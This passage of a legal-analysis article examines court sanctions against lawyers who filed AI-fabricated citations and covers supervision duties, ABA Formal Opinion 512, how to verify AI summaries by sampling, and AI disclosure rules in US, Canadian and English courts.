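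Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, had used a program called First Drafts to write her brief. She practised alone and had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed papers in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes.

Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, was a partner in a Texas firm that had acquired its research software about three months earlier. She told Aycock that the designer had built it for the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said that the software should have covered the whole region. Aycock found that Williams knew the software was not meant for Mississippi law and acted in bad faith by using it anyway.

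Williams's firm also had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify the software's output independently. Aycock found it "particularly egregious" that a partner had disregarded the policy, and counted this as further bad faith, citing Manasco's treatment of Reeves. Williams had also attended courses on AI in 2025, so she could hardly claim not to know the risk. Having no policy did not help Wilson. Earlier in 2026, the Fifth Circuit had held in *Fletcher v. Experian* that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

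| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Aycock's finding | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Drafted Withers's brief with AI | Bad faith | $2,500, a two-year bar from the court and a course on AI and ethics |
| Williams | Researched the city's briefs with AI | Bad faith | $3,500 and a two-year bar from the court |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local counsel for Withers | Carelessness | $1,000 and removal from the case |
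| Mark McClinton | Local counsel for the city | Carelessness | $1,000 and removal from the case |

Wilson and Williams also lost their permission to appear in the case, which left both clients without a lawyer. Aycock referred all four lawyers for discipline.

Ridgeway had discussed Wilson's drafts with her but had not checked the citations. McClinton had not seen the city's filings before Williams filed them, though he had let her add his signature to earlier papers he had not read. Under the court's local rules, the resident lawyer remains responsible for the conduct of the case. *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (Kearney, 2026) describes a similar duty in a federal court in Pennsylvania, where local lawyers swear to make sure their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules.

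Judges agree more on who broke the rules than on whom to punish. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for one company had all violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authority. It released one from further sanctions and penalised the others according to their roles. In the November 2026 order reported by Law360, the Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but spared the local counsel, who had accepted responsibility. Ridgeway and McClinton had also accepted responsibility and reported themselves to the Mississippi Bar, so accepting responsibility cannot explain the different outcomes.

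### What a firm's policy is worth

Butler Snow's policy helped the firm but counted against Reeves. Aycock sanctioned only individual lawyers, so she did not decide whether Williams's firm could have relied on its policy in the same way.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the case in which a lawyer "corrected" false quotations by removing the quotation marks, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge treated a firm's policy much as Manasco had. Brinsa recounts that Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He drafted with a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not repeat it himself when they had finished. When he first wrote to the court, he attributed the errors to an oversight in the paralegal's check.

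The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. The judge counted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and released the firm from the joint responsibility that Rule 11 normally imposes. She ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but did not send him on an ethics course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's training.

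Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require only reasonable efforts from managers, so a firm can comply even when its policy fails. That is fair to the firm, but the standard is low if a warning and a training session satisfy it. Nothing in Manasco's order suggests that anyone at Butler Snow had checked whether lawyers were following the 2023 policy. It was only after her first order that the firm promised a procedure for confirming every citation before filing.

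English judges have demanded more. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the Divisional Court of the High Court considered two matters together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges considered guidance alone insufficient and required professional leaders, including managing partners and the heads of chambers (the shared offices in which barristers practise), to take practical measures so that every lawyer understands and meets their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether those leaders had done so, which Butler Snow would have found harder to answer than the question Manasco asked.

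### Whether Rule 5.3 fits software

Neither Manasco nor Aycock cited Rule 5.1 or 5.3. They could hold the supervisors and local counsel responsible because those lawyers' names were on the filings. The supervision rules matter more when a lawyer's name is not on the filing, or when a bar authority asks how a firm manages its tools.

Rule 5.1 applies directly. Lunsford supervised Reeves, and the duty to make reasonable efforts to keep Reeves within the rules would cover his research methods, whether he used ChatGPT or a library. Rule 5.3 applies if ChatGPT is treated as Reeves's assistant, and adding its citations without reading them would then plainly fall short of reasonable efforts. Paragraph (c) of Rule 5.3, which makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct, fits less well. Reeves asked for cases but did not order invented ones, and he could not knowingly ratify an invention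 he had not noticed.

The argument for applying Rule 5.3 is that Reeves delegated to ChatGPT a job he could have given a paralegal, and the result went to the court under a lawyer's name. The rule already covers more than a firm's employees. In 2012 the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" in the rule's title to "nonlawyer assistance", and a comment now covers outside services such as online storage for client files. A lawyer must choose such a service with care, even though he or she cannot train the company's servers.

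However, much of what lawyers mean by supervision works only with a person. A paralegal who handed in an invented case would be told, understand why it mattered and probably never do it again. Correcting a chatbot does not retrain the model, so a colleague who opens a new conversation may get the same mistake. A supervisor can also ask a paralegal where a case came from and judge the answer. When Schwartz, in *Mata*, asked ChatGPT, he got more generated text. Lunsford trusted Reeves and Cranford because he had worked with them for years. But the vendor of a research tool may replace its model next week, and a good record in Texas is weak evidence of how the next version will perform, or of how the tool will perform in Mississippi.

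This objection seems right about the methods of supervision but wrong about the duty. Training and correction are ways to get "reasonable assurance", and with software a firm can get it by other means. It can limit the tool's tasks, test it on questions with known answers, repeat the test after each update and check its output. Some of this is easier with software than with people, since a paralegal would not answer 500 test questions every month. The danger is that lawyers take the analogy literally and supervise a chatbot by telling it to be accurate, or by having other chatbots review its work, as Mostafavi did in *Noland*.

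For Wilson, who worked alone, Rule 5.3 would add little to Rule 11 and the duty of competence. It adds more in a larger firm, because managers must have measures in place for tools that other people use.

### An internal account or a log of checks

To avoid Butler Snow's failure, a firm could keep a log recording, for every citation in a brief, who opened the case, whether any quotation appears in it and whether the case supports the point. In *Johnson*, the rows for five citations would have been empty, and Cranford could not have assumed that Reeves had checked them. The log works equally well whether a case came from ChatGPT, an old brief or somebody's memory, so the supervisor does not have to know that anyone used AI.

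Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so they would have had no reason to ask for an account of the model's internal workings. They could not have produced one either, because OpenAI does not give ChatGPT's users access to the model's activations. Reeves could have acted on a warning based on the model's internal workings, but he had already disregarded his firm's warning.

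A log covers the cases in the brief, so it cannot show that a tool left out a decision against the client, and Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction. Suppose researchers traced a circuit that makes a model omit unfavourable cases whenever the prompt states the desired conclusion, as Schwartz's prompts did. A supervisor could then tell staff to phrase their questions neutrally and search separately for contrary decisions. Testing the tool could reveal the same fault, but only if someone thought to vary the prompts.

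An internal account of a model might also predict failures before anyone files a brief. If it showed that the model falls back on the general pattern of a citation for states with few cases in its training data, a firm could bar the tool from Mississippi work. But Williams already knew enough from the designer's description, and she could have tried twenty Mississippi questions and checked the answers. Internal evidence would be worth a supervisor's time only if it revealed failures that a sensible test misses. Even then, it would be more useful to whoever chooses the firm's tools than to a partner approving a draft.

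People can also fill in a log without doing the checks, and the remedy is to have someone else repeat the checks. Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to do this after the hearing. Twenty-eight lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases in which the five Butler Snow lawyers had appeared, and found no other fabricated citations. Manasco gave that review and Butler Snow's own as her reason for not suspending Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford from practice in her court.

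## ABA Formal Opinion 512 and how much a lawyer must understand

The lawyers who used AI in *Johnson* and *Withers* had not looked up any of its citations, so neither judge had to decide how much checking would have been enough, or how much a lawyer should know about a tool before using it. The ABA's ethics committee had considered both questions in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). The opinion interprets the Model Rules and is not binding, but it has been influential. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the AI rules for New York's lawyers and courts, treats it as the national baseline.

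### Understanding and checking

The committee asked lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use. They need not become experts in the technology and may "draw on the expertise of others". The committee suggested reading about AI products for lawyers, attending courses and consulting people who know the technology well. Because the tools change quickly, lawyers also have to keep their understanding up to date.

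Lawyers must then check the output, because relying on it without an appropriate degree of independent verification could breach Rule 1.1. The committee said that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the specific task. It accepted that less may be enough when a lawyer only wants ideas or uses a product built for legal work, particularly if past experience with the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

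This allowance does not extend to court papers. Before filing, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority. *Park v. Kim* had set much the same minimum six months earlier. The sliding scale therefore matters mainly for work that no judge will see, such as advice to clients and the review of their documents.

The allowance for products built for lawyers is the weakest part of the opinion. The committee itself cited a Stanford study in which such products gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of research questions. Kathryn Williams, the Texas lawyer in *Withers*, also used a product built for lawyers, but it was not designed for Mississippi law.

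### Investigating a tool's reliability

The committee adapted earlier advice about cloud storage and outsourcing to the vetting of AI tools. It said lawyers should investigate a tool's reliability, security measures and policies, and find out whether it keeps the information they enter. Reliability is much harder to investigate for a language model than for a storage service, because it depends on whether the answers are right, not just on whether files are there when the lawyer needs them. A lawyer can't learn from a vendor's security policy how often the tool leaves an important clause out of a summary.

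Vetting can easily become just a security review. According to Williams, the New York City Bar's 2024 opinion on generative AI recommends outside experts only for security. In New York's court system, a technology division approves AI products for judges and staff, but its approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

Williams argues that a lawyer who investigates accuracy will find little evidence. To decide how far to rely on a tool, the lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Published studies measure only how often a few products failed at a single point in time, not how serious the failures were or how easily people catch them. The experts whom the committee told lawyers to consult have no better evidence. In Williams's view, regulators and firms have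 used procedures such as training, checklists and review policies in place of this evidence, but these procedures cannot show how often a tool fails.

*From Process to Evidence* criticizes the firm's policy in *Withers* for telling lawyers to verify the software's output without indicating how much verification the tool and task required. *Withers* is a poor example of this problem because the lawyer needed no error rate to know that she should look up the cases, and the same article describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate software to support it. The complaint is fairer when checking the output properly means redoing the work.

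### Two thousand contracts

The committee's own example of such work is a lawyer using a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller subset of the contracts and found their summaries accurate, the lawyer would not necessarily have to read the rest. The committee gave no numbers.

Suppose there are 2,000 contracts. The lawyer picks 60 at random, reads them and finds nothing wrong with their summaries. If a share $p$ of all the summaries is faulty, the chance of such a clean result is about $(1-p)^{60}$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

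$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

That is about 4.9 per cent, or about 97 faulty summaries in 2,000. The true number could be zero, but if it were 97, about one in twenty lawyers who ran this test would still find nothing wrong.

| Contracts read, no faults found | Upper bound on fault rate | Faulty summaries in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
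| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |

These figures are slightly too high because they are calculated as if the pile were unlimited, although the sample uses up part of it. One fault among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7 per cent, or 153 summaries. To be 95 per cent confident that no more than two summaries in the whole set are faulty, the lawyer would have to read about 1,260 of the contracts without finding a faulty summary.

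The calculation assumes that the lawyer chose the 60 summaries at random. The first 60 in a folder might all come from one supplier and follow one template. The calculation also assumes that the lawyer notices every fault. If the lawyer notices only four in five faults, the bound rises to about 6.1 per cent, or 122 summaries. A misspelled name counts as much as a missing termination clause, unless the lawyer decides beforehand which faults matter.

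The tool and the contracts must also stay the same. They do if the lawyer runs all 2,000 contracts through the tool at once and then draws the sample from that batch. But the committee wrote of a lawyer who had "previously" tested the tool, and a test of last year's version on last year's contracts gives no such bound for this year's. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a larger set of long ones, a task with which the lawyer has hardly any experience.

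Williams goes further and argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each is a distinct piece of writing and a judgment about one does not carry over to the next. This seems right for a brief, which a lawyer writes once. But the argument is too strong for 2,000 summaries of similar contracts, because a reader can use a fixed standard to decide whether each summary is faulty. The summaries are more like the output of document-review software, which courts have long accepted based on its measured accuracy.

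Another merit of the committee's test is that the lawyer reads the actual contracts. Someone who read only the summaries could spot a contradiction or an odd figure, but not a missing clause. Williams calls such gaps errors of omission and points out that the only way to find them is to redo the work.

Whether a possible 97 faulty summaries is too many depends on what the client will do with them. If the summaries only help a lawyer choose which contracts to read in full, the risk may be acceptable. If the client is buying a company and needs to know which suppliers can end their contracts when the owner changes, one missed clause could cost more than reading every contract. The committee made the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, and assessing the task has to include the consequences of a mistake.

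### Behaviour or inner workings

A lawyer could pass the contract test without knowing anything about how the tool produces a summary. It is unclear whether such a lawyer has the "reasonable understanding" that the committee also requires.

The wording suggests that this is possible. "Capabilities and limitations" are what a tool can and cannot do, and a lawyer can learn them by watching it work. The final text of the EU's AI Act, which the philosophers Kästner and Crook quote, similarly requires people who oversee a high-risk system to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. The 2021 proposal had said "fully" instead of "properly".

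California's State Bar provides a stronger argument, probably unintentionally, that lawyers need not know a model's inner workings. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, presented the state's new guidance on generative AI to the bar's trustees. The guidance warns that even for the people who create these products "there is a lack of clarity as to how it works", yet it requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a system before using it for legal services. If that meant knowing the inner workings, no lawyer in California could use a language model for legal services.

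Lawyers still need to know something about why AI tools give the answers they do. Opinion 512 explains that the tools learn from large collections of text and that limited or outdated text leads to unreliable answers. California's guidance also covers a system's data sources, how it retrieves documents and its common failure modes. A vendor can explain all this in a few pages. The explanation describes how people built the product and what sources it can draw on, and it requires no knowledge of features or circuits.

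Kästner and Crook want more than this. They define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the parts of a system that matter for someone's purposes, so a model can be opaque to one person and clear enough for another. Many existing methods explain a single output, for example by showing which parts of the input influenced it most. In their view, people cannot use such methods to predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar input. They think prediction requires an account of how the system's parts work together, developed the way biologists study an organism. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objected in 2019 that the usual explanations "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing".

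Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of trying to explain complicated ones afterwards. A search for the phrase "change of control" is that simple, since anyone can see that it will miss a clause that makes the same point in other words. Rudin's argument is a good reason to use simple tools for the simple parts of a job, but no tool that simple can summarise a contract, so the argument does not help much with a language model.

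Williams reports that the New York State Bar's AI committee, in its 2026 ethics guidelines, questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work. The committee still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". Partners supervise accountants and forensic experts whose work they could not do themselves, but a supervisor who has no idea how a language model fails doesn't know where to look for errors.

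Suppose the tool reads only the first part of any very long document. Of the 2,000 contracts, 100 are long enough that the tool skips their last pages, and 50 of those have faulty summaries because the skipped pages contain something important. A random sample of 60 contracts has about a one-in-five chance of including none of the 50. A lawyer who knew about the limit could instead check ten of the long contracts at random, and the chance of missing the problem would be less than one in a thousand.

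This is the best argument for understanding a tool, and a lawyer who relies on sampling alone has no good answer to it. In this example, though, the lawyer could learn of the limit from the vendor's documentation or by testing the tool on one very long contract. Research on a model's internals would be more valuable for a fault in what the model had learned, which no documentation would mention, such as CLIP's confusion of labels with objects.

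Williams treats error rates measured from outputs as lower bounds, because customers can usually see only a commercial tool's outputs and some failures come to light only when someone examines its internals. This is a fair warning about next month's contracts, which may trigger faults that the sample did not. It applies less to a batch of summaries that already exists, because a careful reader can check each one against its contract and tell whether it is faulty.

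Explanations also need to be tested. If a researcher claims that a circuit makes a model skip the ends of long contracts, someone has to give the model long contracts and see whether it does. Even then, the explanation would not show how many of the 2,000 summaries are wrong. A lawyer can estimate that number with a good test and no explanation, though an explanation can give the lawyer a reason to run the test. "Reasonable understanding" is therefore best read as knowing how the tool behaves on the task and enough about its design to choose sensible tests.

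### The comparison with medicine

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London argued that people should judge medical AI mainly by whether careful testing shows it to be accurate and reliable.

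Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map may show which area of a chest X-ray influenced a model's diagnosis, but it doesn't show what the model found there. The doctor has to guess, and tends to assume that the model used whatever a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation instead. They were criticizing explanations of single outputs, which Kästner and Crook also find inadequate, though they disagree about the remedy.

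Doctors have also been misled about a treatment's outcome by a plausible mechanism, even when they understood one step of that mechanism correctly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats were known to predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of patients given the placebo.

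A defender of mechanistic explanation can reply that medicine relies on both mechanisms and trials. If pharmacologists know which liver enzyme breaks down a drug, they can predict which other drugs will interfere with it without testing every combination. Kästner and Crook make the same argument about untested inputs, and it is sound. But doctors use the prediction to decide which combinations to avoid or study first, and they still need the trial that showed the drug to be safe and effective.

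Doctors can prescribe a drug such as aspirin without knowing its mechanism because others have tested it, often on thousands of patients, and because its chemistry will be the same next year. Lawyers usually have neither assurance about their AI tools. Williams finds no comparable body of evidence for generative AI in law, and notes that a model's performance is often unstable even within one named version. A lawyer who defends a tool by comparing it to aspirin should therefore expect to be asked for test results.

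Courts and clients may want a legal justification for an AI's output, which neither a mechanism nor an error rate provides. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) discusses lenders in the European Union that use AI to decide who gets credit. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection. This explains the output, but not whether the lender was allowed to count age. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what justifies it, and argues that applicants should receive a legal justification as well as a technical explanation.

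Despite the paper's title, its argument does not support relying on accuracy tests. A lender's model could predict defaults very well and still discriminate unlawfully, and Górski accepts that a technical explanation can help an applicant discover this. Rulings that lawyers must read the cases they cite show that the distinction fits legal work. In a contract summary, the equivalent of a justification is a reference beside each statement to the clause that supports it. A reader can check each reference in seconds without knowing anything about the model. Checking the references will not reveal a clause that the tool left out, so the lawyer still needs the sample.

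### Where regulators have gone since 2024

Some bar authorities have used wording that comes closer than the ABA's to covering AI's inner workings. According to Williams, a New York State Bar task force proposed in 2024 extending the duty of competence to how AI tools operate. According to a summary published by Internet for Lawyers (2026), the Alaska Bar Association's Ethics Opinion 2025-1 allows lawyers to use generative AI if they understand "to a reasonable degree how the technology works". "To a reasonable degree" suggests a general understanding that any lawyer could acquire, and Alaska probably doesn't expect lawyers to study a model's activations.

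The New York State Bar Association's 2026 guidelines are much longer than Opinion 512. They include separate guidelines on the competent use of AI tools, on bias and reliability in "consequential uses", on verifying AI-assisted work, and on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The commentary on competence alone takes up nearly twenty pages. According to Williams, the committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, which makes its instruction to vet tools for accuracy hard to follow. Williams dates the text only to 2026, so this admission and the doubt about supervision may come from a draft earlier than the one the bar approved in October.

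In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its 2023 guidance on generative AI into the comments to the conduct rules, and to address agentic AI. The bar's ethics committee responded by issuing new guidance and proposing amendments to the comments on six rules.

In May 2026, the trustees approved the guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer presented. It divides competence into two duties. Before using a system for legal services, a lawyer must understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations and material risks and benefits. The lawyer must then apply independent judgment to all the outputs used in the work, "reviewing, verifying, and correcting" them. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, because updates can change it, and when they use it for new legal tasks. The 2023 version had advised that a lawyer "should" understand the technology's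 risks and benefits, which the new version changes to "must".

The guidance requires lawyers to supervise agentic systems more closely as the systems become more autonomous. Lawyers must know when a system can act without a prompt, what data it can access and what safeguards prevent errors. They may not let it file documents or communicate with a court by itself. These requirements all concern what the system is allowed to do, which a lawyer can find in its settings and documentation.

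The first draft of the rule amendments, which the ethics committee approved in March 2026, would have departed from Opinion 512. A new comment on competence said a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client (LawSites, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). Read literally, the comment would have required the lawyer with 2,000 contracts to verify every summary, so testing a subset would have saved no work.

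After public comments, the committee narrowed the text in June. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comment that would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about every aspect of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The comment would specifically require verification only for legal authorities. Lawyers would have to confirm that the cases they cite to a client or another party exist and that the citations are accurate. For courts, a comment on Rule 3.3 would add that no authority may be fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The revision was sensible because a lawyer can check every citation with reasonable effort and a single invented one can do serious harm, while the right amount of checking for a contract summary depends on the tool and the stakes.

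The second comment period closed on 6 August. The proposal has since gone out for comment again, with a deadline of 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page. Separately, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of AI laws in autumn 2026 that include limits on the use of AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reported that the law firm Holland & Knight noted California was one of the first states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly by legislation.

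Until the rule comments are final, a California lawyer who wants to rely on a tested sample has to work from the May guidance. Its call for independent judgment on all outputs reads like the March draft. But the guidance measures the required review by the "learning and skill reasonably necessary for the representation", which leaves some room to argue that a careful sample is enough.

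## Disclosure orders and New York's Part 161

Bar guidance covers what lawyers should do before they file. Since 2023, many judges have also required lawyers to tell the court about their use of AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) reports that hundreds of US judges have issued orders, rules or guidance on the subject.

### The Texas certificate and the rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

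Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, issued the first of these orders in 2023, while Judge Castel was still considering sanctions in *Mata*. His order required lawyers to file a certificate stating either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. Starr wrote that AI programs act "according to computer code rather than conviction", and he promised to strike the filings of any lawyer who did not file a certificate, according to The Texas Lawbook.

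A lawyer could sign the certificate without telling Starr whether AI had drafted anything, because it offered two alternatives in one sentence. The template, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas's *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024), covers "any filing in this case", so the lawyer's promise to check text extends to filings not yet written.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a similar certificate from everyone who filed there. Filers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that a human had checked all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis, for accuracy. After public comments, the court announced in June 2024 that it would not adopt the rule, but reminded lawyers that using AI would not excuse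 an otherwise sanctionable filing. It later held in *Fletcher v. Experian*, without any special rule, that ignorance of the risk was no excuse either.

Starr's own court adopted a rule that is almost the reverse of his certificate. A party that prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge may order the party to identify which parts were prepared that way. A party that omits the disclosure certifies that no part of the brief was prepared with AI. The rule does not require anyone to state that they checked the text. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), which led to New York's Part 161, includes the rule in a survey of court rules.

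### How New York decided against disclosure

The committee has more than 40 members, including judges, lawyers and academics. It worried that New York's state judges would each write their own AI rule, as many federal judges had. Its survey found conflicting standing orders within the mortgage foreclosure section of a Chicago court. Two required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, even to analyse an opponent's document, while under a third the use of AI "need not be disclosed".

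The committee argues against disclosure on the ground that a lawyer who files false material faces sanctions whether or not AI produced it. In its view, how the lawyer drafted a paper does not matter to the court if the lawyer has reviewed it properly and removed any errors.

The first half of this is clearly right, but the second assumes that a proper review removes every error. Reviewers miss things, so a judge with little time might reasonably look harder at a brief drafted by a chatbot. But disclosure would not help the judge much, because lawyers who don't check their citations are probably also the least likely to disclose, and as more lawyers use AI, the label will apply to most briefs.

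The committee also opposed bans, because software companies build AI into ordinary programs and a lawyer may use it unknowingly. A 2023 order by Judge Christopher Boyko in Ohio, for example, bans using AI to prepare any filing but exempts Westlaw, LexisNexis, Google and Bing. The legal databases have since added AI features, and Google now displays AI answers above its search results.

### What Part 161 says

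The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules on 25 March 2026, effective 1 June. Part 161 applies to civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts. Under its statement of policy, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers, and filers "should not be required, upon submitting papers, to disclose" that they used it.

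The phrase "upon submitting papers" means a judge can still ask about AI later, for instance after finding a suspicious citation. Part 161 also does not cover evidence, since the authenticity of a recording may depend on whether someone made it with AI.

The committee's draft covered only generative AI, but the final text covers AI in general. Gerald Lebovits, a trial judge in Manhattan, points out in *AI and the Courts* (2026) that this leaves its scope uncertain. He asks whether it covers AI search functions in legal databases and the summaries that search engines display automatically.

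Part 161 lets judges adopt their own rules on AI and encourages them to use the model rule in its appendix. Under the model rule, anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a paper should understand its "capabilities and limitations", a phrase that also appears in Opinion 512. The filer must carefully review the paper and "independently ensure" that nothing in it, such as a case or a statute, is "fabricated or fictitious". By signing, the filer certifies that this review took place and that the paper contains no such material. A judge may impose sanctions if either statement is untrue.

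The statement about content is strict. Rule 11 limits its certification to what the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry, but the model rule has no such limit. A lawyer who opens every cited case but misses one invented quotation has done the review and still certified something false. Judges can be lenient about the penalty. In August 2026 Lebovits, who has not adopted an AI rule of his own, assumed that a brief before him contained one quotation fabricated by AI and imposed no sanction.

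The certification is also narrow. A real case cited for a point it does not support is not obviously "fictitious", so a judge would probably have to apply the older rules on false statements and frivolous arguments.

In a June 2026 notice, the New York State Unified Court System described the duty to review as if it bound every lawyer who uses AI, although the wording comes from the model rule. The difference matters little in practice, because anyone who signs a paper filed in a New York court already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is not frivolous, and judges were punishing fabricated citations before June. *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* (2026), from the newsletter Bad Faith, mentions a $7,500 sanction in January against a lawyer who had cited six fictitious cases. Lebovits reports that in May an appeals court imposed a $250 sanction on a litigant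 without a lawyer for citing one.

### Judges who still require disclosure

In late July 2026, after Part 161 had taken effect, Lebovits looked up six state judges' rules and found that five still required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn requires the most. Every motion must state whether the lawyer used generative AI and, if so, name the tool and identify the documents and passages it produced. The lawyer must certify that someone reviewed this material for accuracy, and must alert the court to hallucinations in an opponent's papers. On Staten Island, Justice Catherine DiDomenico requires only that lawyers affirm they have confirmed the accuracy of AI-generated content and citations.

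These judges are acting within Part 161, which sets out what courts "should" do and leaves the rest to their discretion. Bad Faith concludes that the court system deliberately ratified the patchwork of rules. The committee's memorandum suggests the outcome was less deliberate, because the committee hoped to avoid a "hodgepodge of conflicting part rules" while respecting judges' independence. A state senate bill, S2698, would require lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI in briefs and certify that a human had reviewed them, but it had not advanced by the spring of 2026.

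Part 161 does not bind federal judges in New York, whose requirements also vary. In November 2025, as Greenberg Traurig reported, Judge Vernon Broderick required lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a document and to certify that they had checked the parts it drafted. He did not require certification when they used it for research, which is how Schwartz got the invented cases in *Mata*.

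Judge John Cronan's rule is better designed, and of all these rules it comes closest to requiring a log of checks. A lawyer who signs an AI-assisted filing must attach a certification stating whether they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy and, if so, describing in detail how they verified the authorities and facts. Cranford, who signed the motions in *Johnson*, would have had to write that he had proofread his supervisor's additions for grammar.

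### Canada and England

A Federal Court of Canada notice requires any document containing AI-generated content to include a declaration in its first paragraph. The court's one-sentence sample states only that AI "was used to generate content in this document". The declaration need not name the tool or say that anyone checked its output, though the notice also asks parties to consider certain principles when they use AI. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence included the notice in its survey, which used a list of court rules last updated in June 2025.

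In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, held a consultation in early 2026. It proposed that lawyers would not need to make a general declaration about AI use for documents such as written arguments, provided that a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them. It proposed stricter rules for evidence. Lawyers would declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, and experts would state how they had used AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. The consultation closed in April. The proposals did not themselves change the court rules.

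Like New York's policy, the English proposals treat a lawyer's argument differently from evidence. A judge can test an argument by reading the cases, but the value of a witness's statement depends on whether it is the witness's own account.

### What lawyers have to reveal

The table shows what a lawyer who has used AI must state under some of these rules.

| Rule | That AI was used | Which tool | That someone checked the output | How the tool reached its result |
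|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr's certificate | No | No | Yes | No |
| Northern District of Texas rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| Federal Court of Canada | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge Cronan | Yes | No | Yes, with the steps taken | No |
| Justice Maslow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York's model rule | No | No | Yes, by signing | No |

None of these rules requires a lawyer to explain how the tool reached its result. The committee's survey records whether each rule prohibits AI, requires disclosure, requires certification or only warns of the risks, and has no category for explanations. The committee disclosed that it had compiled the survey with Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, and had not comprehensively reviewed the results, which is more than it wanted courts to make lawyers disclose.

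Some federal judges in the Northern District of California come a little closer to asking how an AI answer was produced. One of their orders requires lawyers to keep a record of every prompt in case it becomes relevant. Prompts can show that a lawyer asked only for favourable cases, as Schwartz did, but not what happened inside the model. An opponent may also be unable to obtain them. Lebovits notes that in June 2026 a New York judge quashed a subpoena for a self-represented litigant's prompts, treating them as conditionally protected case preparation.

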